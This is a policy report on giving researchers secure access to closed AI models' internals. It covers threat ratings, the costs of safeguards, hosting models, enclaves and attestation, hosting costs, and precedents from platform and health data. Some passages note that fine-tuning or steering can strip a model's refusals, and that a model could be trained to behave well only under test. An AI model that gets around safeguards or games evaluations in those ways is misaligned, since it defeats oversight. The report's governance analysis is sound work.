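| Weaponisation (using the model for real-world harm) | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
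| Lingering access (an account that outlasts its permission) | Medium | Not rated | High |

"High" means that access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and reported incidents, and many of those incidents did not involve outside evaluators.

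Two of the rows are too broad for someone designing an interface. "Reading internals" covers both looking at a single activation and downloading all the weights. The matrix gives direct theft of the weights as a reason for the high theft rating, and a weight file left in badly configured cloud storage as an example of accidental exposure. Neither could happen to a researcher who receives activations but never holds the weights, so her access should rate lower for theft and accidental exposure, though not zero.

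"Changing internals" covers both steering a model for one run and rewriting its weights. The report defines manipulation as a lasting change that affects every later user. An intervention on NDIF ends with the run, and an adapter on Tinker changes only its owner's version of the model, so the high rating for manipulation fits people who can write to the shared weights but not users of either service. The high ratings for safety bypass and weaponisation still apply to these users, because one user could do harm with their own altered version.

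The matrix rates query access as a higher risk than read access for safety bypass because people usually get around safeguards with cleverly written prompts. Each rating covers one type of access by itself. A researcher with read access can almost always send prompts too, so the lower rating doesn't mean she poses less risk.

### Bypassing safeguards

Fine-tuning a model or changing its activations can remove its refusals. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do, who is using it, and whether anything checks its output.

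Using write access to remove a model's refusals adds little risk when official evaluators already have a version with fewer safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, tells developers to give evaluation teams, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues include a version without safety training even at AL1, their lowest access level. Write access adds much more risk on a service for a wider group of researchers, who would otherwise get only the safeguarded model.

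Reading internals poses a less direct risk. A researcher who learns how a model's safeguards work could use that knowledge against the public product, and so could anyone who reads her published work. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about evaluators who test a company's safety filters, because a leaked list of the weaknesses they find would help attackers.

### Copying the model or its secrets

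A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to stop them. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese companies and described the extraction of billions of tokens from American models. All of this happened through products, without access to activations.

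People can make a better copy of a model when they have richer information about it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July, to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from its users.

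Activations contain information that the written reasoning leaves out, so they might improve a copy further, although none of these reports tests this. But evaluators at AL1 already see the raw reasoning, which Anthropic says copiers want most. A developer that trusts evaluators with that reasoning has a weaker case for refusing them a modest number of activations.

APIs have also leaked parts of a model's parameters. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Nicholas Carlini and others used a product API to recover part of a commercial language model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

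A rule against sharing weights isn't enough to protect a model, because some data derived from activations could let someone reconstruct parameters. Casper and colleagues argue that the rule isn't strictly necessary either, since a few weights probably reveal little of importance. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and have the disputes adjudicated. The Code of Practice calls for a security review of any software interface with access to unreleased parameters.

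Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

### Accidental exposure and stolen accounts

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A research interface would have prevented that leak, because the researchers would have had no copy to pass on.

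They would still have had accounts, though, and accounts can leak too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. If the contractor's account had also allowed access to activations and training, the group might have gained that access as well. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar theft outside AI development. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, then used the tokens to copy large volumes of data.

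### What each safeguard costs research

A host can reduce all of these risks, but most of the measures also take something away from researchers:

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| Allow reading before writing | Safety bypass | No tests of what causes a behaviour |
| Limit layers and volume | Copying | Patterns are harder to locate |
| Keep output filters on | Safety bypass | The model's full abilities stay hidden |
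| Vet users | All three | Newcomers and critics may be shut out |
| Log activity | Copying, stolen accounts | The developer may see the tests |
| Make credentials expire | Stolen or forgotten accounts | Long studies and replications need renewals |
| Check results before release | Copying, accidental exposure | Delay, and possible censorship |

Granting read access before write access makes sense if the main worry is misuse. It makes less sense if the main worry is copying, because a read call can send out large amounts of internal data, while a steering call can return a single score. A developer concerned about its secrets might sensibly allow small steering experiments before it allows anyone to download activations. For write access, Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model manipulation as high, but their table of recommended controls has no row for it. The obvious control for a research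 interface is to keep each user's changes away from the shared weights, as NDIF and Tinker already do.

Volume limits work best when they count the data that leaves the host, as in Bau's proposal for NDIF. The Code of Practice also recommends limiting the rate of output to make parameters harder to steal. A cap on output would hardly affect researchers who need only averages or scores, but anyone who needed activations in bulk would have to process them on the host's machines. Limiting the number of runs would be worse, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out about public products, rate limits can stop evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically significant result.

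Output filters cause a similar problem, because an evaluator can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or a filter has hidden it. However, many experiments on internals don't need the dangerous text. For example, a researcher testing whether an internal pattern predicts refusals needs to know only whether the model refused. The host could withhold the reply and tell her whether it was a refusal when it returns her probe scores. But someone measuring how much a model could help with a cyberattack would need to read the reply, so the host would have to switch the filter off for her.

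Distillation defences can also remove controls that researchers need. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the amount of data that copiers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. One measure, as 许 describes it, stops new API accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation with some recent models. But the three best auditing tools in AuditBench all depended on controlling the exact text the model received, so a research interface would have to restore that control for approved users.

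Approving users takes time, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, supports vetting researchers before they reach sensitive parts of a system, then monitoring and limiting what they do. It also warns that researchers face legal risks, such as claims that they broke a company's terms of service. Hurel and colleagues propose contract terms that include legal protection for good-faith research. A host could offer this protection when it vets users.

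Vetting may also come to depend on nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company cut off every customer to comply, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. An international study that relied on either model would have had to stop immediately.

Logging outsiders' sessions can improve security but expose evaluators' tests to the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend that hosts log and review sessions, which would help them notice a stolen account or a series of harmless requests that together reveal a secret. But under the Code of Practice, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Evaluators have good reason to refuse, since a developer that knows the tests could train its model to pass them. As a compromise,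 hosts could record who made each call, which call it was and how much data left the system, but not the prompts or results. This would catch bulk copying but could miss an attack visible only in the content of the requests.

Credentials that expire automatically are the least burdensome safeguard on the list. A researcher loses little if her account closes when the project ends, provided she can reopen it to repeat the experiment on the same version of the model.

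Checking results before release is harder to do fairly. A reviewer might reasonably stop a file that contains far more activations than the study needed, but a developer could also use the review to delay an embarrassing finding. Setting a deadline and reviewing only the data leaving the system, not the conclusions, would help. Dangerous discoveries need separate rules, and Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators report them to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

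All these checks also need staff. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people with the right experience, and that those people may already be busy. Standard procedures would reduce the work, because companies wouldn't have to negotiate new terms for every study.

### Do open-weight models already allow all this?

Anyone can download a strong open-weight model and change its activations or retrain it, with no vetting, filters or logs. Someone who wants help with something harmful therefore has little reason to apply for a monitored account on a research service. If an open model is just as capable, access to a closed one adds almost no risk of misuse.

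The usual reply to the argument from open models is that the best closed models are more capable. RUSI reports that the gap has narrowed sharply and that some open models come close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, but that closed models still have an advantage in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit software flaws. The argument is therefore weaker for closed models that are still ahead. A developer could offer the full set of calls on an older model that open ones have caught up with, and keep tighter limits on its newest. Researchers would find this useful, but they couldn't assume that findings from the older model also held for the newest one.

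Open models do much less to ease concerns about copying, because a competitor can still want a closed model's secrets when a good open model is free. Some of the open models' strength may come from copying. NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation is the core of the development strategy of the Chinese companies they name, three of which (Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI) publish strong open-weight models. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. If this is right, a leak of trade secrets could also lead to misuse.

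A research interface that leaked freely could therefore help copiers close the gap that makes closed models riskier to open up. But the known copying campaigns used millions of exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Access limited to a few hundred vetted researchers with capped downloads would give copiers far less material than the products these companies already sell to the public.

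## Who should host the models?

Whoever runs the servers decides who gets an account, what the logs record and how long each version of a model stays available. A developer that hosts the interface makes these decisions for studies of its own product. A neutral host would have less reason to protect the developer's reputation, but it could run a closed model only if the developer trusted it with the weights.

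The table compares four arrangements. NDIF is an example of the first. Tinker came close to the second when it offered Inkling 2 Small with closed weights, but it didn't expose activations. No frontier developer has announced the third. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is an example of the fourth.

| | Neutral host, open weights | Developer's own servers | Neutral or public host, closed weights | Developer's premises |
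|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The host and anyone who downloads them | The developer | The developer and the host | The developer |
| Who can refuse an experiment? | The host, but the researcher can go elsewhere | The developer | The host, and the developer if it has a veto | The developer |
| Who can watch? | The host | The developer | The host | The developer |
| Who pays? | A public funder | The developer or the user | A public funder, users or developers | Whoever the contract names |
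| Who keeps old versions? | Anyone with a copy | The developer, if it chooses | The host, if the contract allows | The developer, if it chooses |
| Who answers for a leak? | The host, for users' data only | Mostly the developer | The contract has to settle this | The visitor or the developer, depending on fault |

### Refusals, bills and leaks

A host's refusal to run an experiment matters least when the model's weights are open. If NDIF turned an experiment down, the researcher could rent processors and run it herself. If the model were available only on its developer's servers, she would have no alternative. The developer could also block the experiment without openly refusing it, by leaving the call she needs out of the interface.

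A neutral host looks better on this point, but a developer would probably ask for a veto before handing over its weights. An unlimited veto would remove much of the benefit, so the contract could let the developer object only on security grounds and within a few days, with an arbitrator to settle disputes.

The company that runs a server can also normally read whatever is in the server's memory. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service meant to prevent this, and lists the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself among the parties that could otherwise see a customer's data. A developer that hosts the interface could therefore read an evaluator's tests even if it had promised not to store them. A neutral host could read them too, but it has no model of its own to train on them. Bau's related argument for neutral hosts is that people who customise a model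 don't want to give their training data to a developer that may compete with them.

Whoever pays for hosting can usually stop the work. A developer can withdraw a free service, and a public grant can run out. User fees avoid both problems but shut out poorer research groups.

Liability is hardest to settle when a public institution hosts a model with closed weights. A leak could cost the developer far more than a university could pay, so a university would be unwise to accept unlimited liability. A government could cover the loss, or the developer could accept part of the risk in return for control over security. If the developer hosts the model, the weights stay on its own servers, and a researcher would mainly be liable for breaking the terms or losing her password.

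### The "deeper-than-black-box" proposals

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend hosting arrangements for evaluations that use some or all of a model's internals. They prefer on-site work, which gives the most control over sensitive systems, but say it is not currently feasible. AI has no equivalent of the international agency that nuclear inspectors work under, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying.

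That objection applies mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. Companies can invite evaluators in without a treaty, as OpenAI has done, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits in the meantime.

For remote evaluations, Tlaie and Farrell recommend that the host limit which queries evaluators can make, isolate the network and restrict its bandwidth. The host would also check that nobody had swapped the model, and keep logs that nobody could alter. Contracts would include confidentiality clauses with clear penalties but would still protect whistleblowers. Tlaie and Farrell want public bodies to handle sensitive areas such as national security, and private assessors to supply specialist skills and extra capacity.

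Their list of threats ranges from an evaluator accidentally posting an access key online to a state-sponsored attempt to steal the weights. A university could manage the risk of leaked keys by using keys that expire, but the risk of state-sponsored theft is a much stronger argument against giving a university closed frontier weights.

Tlaie and Farrell considered trusted execution environments the most promising way to keep the model private from the evaluator and the evaluator's data private from the model's owner. In March 2025 they didn't know whether the technology could handle models with billions of parameters, but it now can.

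### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator can't normally read or alter. Remote attestation is the process by which an outsider checks what software the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the two work together:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
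2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who copied the memory would get unreadable data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. The researcher sends a random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing that number, the hashes and a new public key. The random number shows that the report is fresh.
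5. She compares the hashes with the ones she expects. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program, she can work out the expected hashes herself or rely on someone she trusts to do it.
6. If everything matches, she sends her prompts and code through an encrypted channel tied to the key in the report. The developer makes the same checks and sends the weights.
7. The enclave runs the experiment, returns the result that both sides agreed to release, and shuts down.

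These steps work if both sides can read all the code. But a developer may want to hide how its model runs, and an evaluator may want to hide how she scores the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays but not sending data over the network.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical alternative, can show which model produced an output without revealing the model. But according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

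### Pilots with real models

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the code.

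In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tested a compressed Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics processor.

Newer graphics processors support enclaves directly. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first pilot with a proprietary model and secret tests. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google couldn't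 see the prompts.

The pilot offered weaker protection than the full design. Gemini's software used proprietary operations that were too hard to replace for the pilot, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all the code. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues say an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. An evaluator who distrusts the developer would be safer using another company's cloud, but the developer would then have to trust that company with its encrypted weights.

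All three pilots tested the models' outputs without reading or changing activations. Research on internals may also be slower in an enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), written by two people from a confidential-computing company, reports that well-configured enclaves on B200 processors slowed inference by about 1 to 3 per cent and training on eight processors by 10 to 13 per cent. NVIDIA measured losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent in processing speed on a model with 397 billion parameters, almost the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

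These small losses depend on CUDA graphs, the recorded steps that fast inference engines replay. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, each token took about 181 separate instructions to the processor, and the enclave added roughly 12 microseconds to each instruction. The time per token rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds without a recording, but only from 2,500 to 2,589 with one. A host that turned off CUDA graphs to make ordinary hooks work could expect the larger slowdown. OrigaMI, which keeps them on, should avoid most of it, but Asad and Grunseid didn't test interventions.

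### Is the research model the one the public uses?

A developer could serve researchers a different model from the one in its product, by mistake or on purpose. To check, researchers could send the same questions to the research interface and the product, then compare the answers. *KBF* (2026) describes a method of this kind that doesn't need the weights. However, the product may add instructions and filters, so the answers could differ even if the weights were identical.

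Matching answers don't prove that a provider is running the model it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of compressed versions, but accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. They also point out that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

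Token probabilities allow a better test. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) takes replies from a service and measures how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If a reply's total surprise is 60, the expected value is 40 and the standard deviation is 5, then z is 4. The method adjusts for the service's likely sampling settings, then counts the replies with z above 3. It flags the service if that count is higher than honest services normally produce.

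*API-TAIL* assumes that the auditor has the advertised model's weights. With a research interface, she might not need them, because she could collect replies from the public product and ask the research host to score them. This would test whether the research model could plausibly have generated those replies. The host would have to return the probabilities of the tokens in each reply, as well as the expected surprise and its spread.

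A service can still substitute a closely related model without being detected. In one test with 200 requests, a service secretly answered 10 per cent of them with the previous release of the same model. *API-TAIL* detected the substitution 69 per cent of the time when the old release's replies came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform.

Attestation gives stronger evidence, but only if the public service uses it too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave publishes a record that links the hash of the weights to the audit's code, data and result. When the public service starts, its own enclave checks that its weights have the same hash and stops if they don't. Users can then get a signed record linking a reply they receive to the audited model. If only the research service ran in an enclave, the researcher would know that its weights hadn't changed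 between visits, but not that the public was using them.

A mismatch doesn't always mean deception. Compressing a model changes its hash, so Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and certify which original it came from. Evaluators may also ask for a version without safety training. And someone worried about what a company does with its strongest unreleased model would need a match with that model rather than the public version.

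### What attestation can't prove

A matching hash shows that the enclave loaded particular software or weights, but not that the software is free of bugs or that a call labelled "layer 30" reads layer 30. So the host would still need to publish tests of its naming layer. Attestation also can't rule out that the developer trained the model to behave well on tests.

The machine's location also matters. SecurityWeek reports that security researchers with physical access broke the protections of recent Intel and AMD processors, which also let them break the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to stop such attacks. An enclave in a developer's own building therefore protects the researcher from that developer less than the signed report suggests. If the enclave is in a university's building, the developer is likewise less protected from the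 university.

A public host for closed weights would need strong physical security as well as enclaves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for processors that verify one another before exchanging data, and restricts who can enter the building unescorted. Such security is hard to achieve even for a specialised government body. UK AISI's 1 October update on its own frontier evaluations describes security changes and "the work that remains".

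### What hosting would cost

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB. The number of 80 GB processors that a host needs to hold it is:

810 / 80 = 10.1, so at least eleven

Eleven processors have 880 GB of memory, which leaves 70 GB after the model is loaded. The model stores about half a megabyte of attention keys and values for each token, so 70 GB is enough to process about eight texts of 16,000 tokens at once if no activations are saved. Hosts usually rent these processors in machines of eight, so they would need two machines. Newer B200 processors each have 183 GB of usable memory, so one machine of eight can hold the model with 654 GB left over.

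Schnabl and colleagues give a 2025 price of $0.89 an hour for an L40S, a cheaper processor with 48 GB of memory. Seventeen of them would barely hold the weights, for about $15 an hour or $133,000 a year. That is a minimum, because the weights would leave almost no working memory and these processors lack the fast direct links needed to run a model split across them.

Rental prices for larger processors vary with the market and the length of the contract. The table below assumes an illustrative $4 an hour for each B200. At $2 an hour, the yearly costs would be half as much.

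| Parameters, at two bytes each | Weights | Fewest 80 GB processors | Fewest B200s | Machines of eight B200s | Assumed rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 5 | 1 | $280,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 11 | 2 | $561,000 |
| 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 125 | 55 | 7 | $1.96 million |

A national research funder could afford to host one frontier model. But keeping six five-trillion-parameter models loaded, two from each of three developers, would cost it about $11.8 million a year for renting the machines, before staff and security, even when nobody was running experiments. A developer can host its own current models much more cheaply because it already runs them for paying customers and could add research requests to the same machines.

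Enclaves are also harder to use with larger models. Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight processors in one machine and didn't measure traffic between machines. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many machines as the next step. For now, a public host could rely on enclaves more confidently for models that fit in one machine, which can hold up to about a trillion parameters at one byte each.

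### Keeping old versions for replication

Storing old versions costs much less than running them. The 810 GB of weights fit on one ordinary hard drive. At the assumed rent, running the model for four weeks a year would cost about $21,500, compared with $280,000 for the full year. A host could therefore keep every version that appears in a published study and load each one for a few scheduled weeks.

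Developers have little commercial reason to keep old versions available, and OpenAI's shutdown of o4-mini shows that retiring a model can also remove the versions customers have fine-tuned. A developer that hosts its own interface should state in advance how long each research version will remain available. If a version turned out to be dangerous, the developer could suspend access without deleting the weights.

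Researchers could publish the hash of the weights with their results, so that a later team could check that the host had restored the right version. The host should also keep the serving software, because an update can change what a call returns. If the model runs in an enclave, keeping old versions can conflict with security, because a careful user would reject old firmware with known flaws. The host would then have to update the firmware and rerun a few reference experiments to confirm that the results hadn't changed.

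A neutral host for closed weights would do best to start with retired models. A developer gains little from running them, and the secrets in them are worth less than those in its newest model. They are also often smaller, which makes them cheaper to host. Researchers would still depend on the developer for access to current models, but they could repeat earlier studies of retired ones without the developer's permission.

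## What do data-access regimes in other fields show?

Researchers in other fields already study sensitive data that they can't take away with them, such as platform data, medical records and business surveys. Their access schemes deal with many of the problems a model host would face, and some have run long enough to show their weaknesses. The table compares an EU law, a health-records service, a national statistics office and a voluntary scheme at Facebook.

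| | EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | OpenSAFELY | UK Office for National Statistics | Social Science One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the researcher? | A national regulator | NHS England | The UK Statistics Authority | Academic reviewers |
| Who decides on the request? | The regulator in the platform's home country | NHS England | An independent panel and the data's owner | Academics chose projects; Facebook chose what to release |
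| Where does the analysis run? | Wherever the regulator specifies | On the record companies' servers | In a secure room or over an approved connection | On Facebook's system |
| What may leave? | Depends on the request | Checked summaries | Checked summaries | Findings, without Facebook's approval |
| How long does it take? | 80 working days for a first decision | About six weeks for the first study | Often months | 22 months from announcement to main dataset |
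| What went wrong? | Early requests stalled | Covid research only, for five years | Slow approvals | Late and faulty data |

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Social media companies used to give researchers data voluntarily, and some stopped. Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must use the data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children.

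For data that anyone can see on the site, researchers apply to the platform itself under Article 40(12). For non-public data they use Article 40(4), which became usable in late October 2025. Here the decision belongs to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each member state appoints to enforce the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), a delegated act that fills in the details of the law, sets out the procedure:

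1. The researcher applies through an EU portal. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish coordinator's guide, she must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. She must also show that she needs the data, that her project concerns systemic risk in the EU, and that she will publish the results free of charge.
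2. The coordinator in the platform's home country has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. She can apply through her own country's coordinator, but its assessment is only advice.
3. If the answer is yes, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" that names the data, the deadline and the means of access. It also publishes a summary.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, and it has to propose an alternative. The coordinator rules within another 15 days.
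5. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and its decision stands if the mediation fails.

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the first decision takes 80 working days, the changes take 30 days, and mediation takes 65 working days (5 + 20 + 40). The total is nearly eight months, before any extension or court case. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that a platform can also challenge the reasoned request in court in Ireland, where most of the big platforms have their EU base.

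The coordinator also decides where the analysis runs. It can have the platform send the data to the researcher, or require a secure environment that the platform or a third party operates. The operator must keep access logs and supply enough computing power for the project. The platform must provide codebooks and changelogs, and can't forbid standard analysis software unless the reasoned request allows it to.

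Under the European Commission's approach to trade secrets, a platform's commercial interests may justify a more restrictive means of access, such as a secure environment, but they aren't automatic grounds for refusal. AI developers also cite trade secrets when they object to opening their models' internals, and a host could apply the same rule to that objection.

### The first requests and the first fine

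Early applicants found the procedure harder than they had expected. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team couldn't establish that its members worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

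They had prepared the request like a grant application, even though two members had taken part in a pilot on Article 40. They now advise researchers to treat a request as a legal case and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities with few such staff will find this difficult.

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). In mid-September they still hadn't approved any, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Earlier that month, however, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch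 was already using Article 40(4) access to study the AI summaries in Google's search results. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken a pending request for a successful one, since AlgorithmWatch announced in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it had made one of the first requests.

The only fine so far concerns public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines a partly redacted version of the decision published by the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee. X had no defined process for assessing applications during the first five months, and later mentioned only three part-time employees who did the work. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications. The Commission also ruled that X had acted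 unlawfully by banning researchers from collecting public posts with their own software.

Researchers' own reports suggest that access depends heavily on which company is deciding. In a tracker based on these reports, X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Bruns. The applications may have differed in quality, but both companies were applying the same law. By October 2025 the European Commission had issued preliminary findings on researchers' access against four platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*). The law allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

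Article 40 will soon apply to a frontier developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and lawyers disagree about how much of the rest of the product it covers. OpenAI's obligations begin in January 2027, and vetted researchers will then be able to request data about ChatGPT, but probably not access to its activations. The delegated act's examples of data include engagement histories, product test results and content moderation records, which a company already has on file. But nobody has computed the activations for a researcher's new prompt, so OpenAI could say that the data don't exist.

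The law leaves room for that argument because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by reading the word to mean ready-made, aggregated numbers. Regulators have stronger access powers than researchers. They can demand that a platform explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, under the text quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

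### OpenSAFELY sends code to the records

OpenSAFELY is a service for research on patient records held by English family doctors. A team led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford built it in spring 2020 with the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the companies that store the records. Its first study, published in *Nature*, used the records of 17 million adults to identify which were most likely to die of Covid-19. The preprint appeared in early May 2020, about six weeks after work began. The service now covers about 58 million people, and well over a hundred projects have used it.

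OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyze patient records without browsing them, for example to find out whether a drug raises the risk of a stroke. NHS England, which is legally responsible for the data, first approves the project. The researcher then defines the patients and variables she needs, and OpenSAFELY generates random dummy data in the same format. She writes her analysis in a language such as R or Python, tests it on the dummy data and submits it. The server extracts the variables from the real records and runs her code on them in an isolated container with no internet connection.

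Researchers using OpenSAFELY get back only summaries, such as tables and charts, and only after two trained people have checked them. Under its guidance, researchers should remove counts of seven or fewer and round the rest, so that nobody can recognise a patient. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of every job and expects researchers to publish their code.

OpenSAFELY accepts arbitrary code, as NNsight now does, but the code receives only the extracted variables. A closed model's host could keep users' code away from the weights in the same way. This would suit analysis after a run better than interventions, which have to change the model while it runs.

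In OpenSAFELY, the health-record companies run the servers but don't choose the research projects. An AI developer could accept the same arrangement, running the model while an outside body approves the studies.

The weak point is the dummy data, which let a researcher check whether her code runs but not whether the results make sense. She may discover only on the real records that doctors hardly ever fill in a field she relied on. NNsight's model skeletons, which lack weights, have the same limitation.

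OpenSAFELY's legal basis caused more trouble than its technology. The government authorised it as an emergency measure and limited it to Covid-19 research until 2025, although the same software could have answered questions about cancer or diabetes. In one month of 2021, more than a million people opted out of a rival plan to copy family doctors' records into a central database, and the government suspended the plan.

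### Secure rooms and the five safes

Statistics offices have the longest experience of letting outsiders analyse confidential records. In the early 2000s Felix Ritchie and colleagues at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) began to organise their decisions around five questions, now known as the five safes. Data services in many countries use them:

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data?
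- Safe people: can the researcher be trusted, and does she know the rules?
- Safe settings: does the place of work prevent unauthorised copying?
- Safe data: how much could the records reveal about a person or a firm?
- Safe outputs: could anyone be identified from the results?

A service can hold very detailed data if the room is secure and the users are well trained. Someone who wants to study firms' wages at the ONS first takes a course on confidentiality and passes a test. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits her for five years. An independent panel reviews each project, the department that owns the data also has to agree, and a researcher who misuses the data can go to prison.

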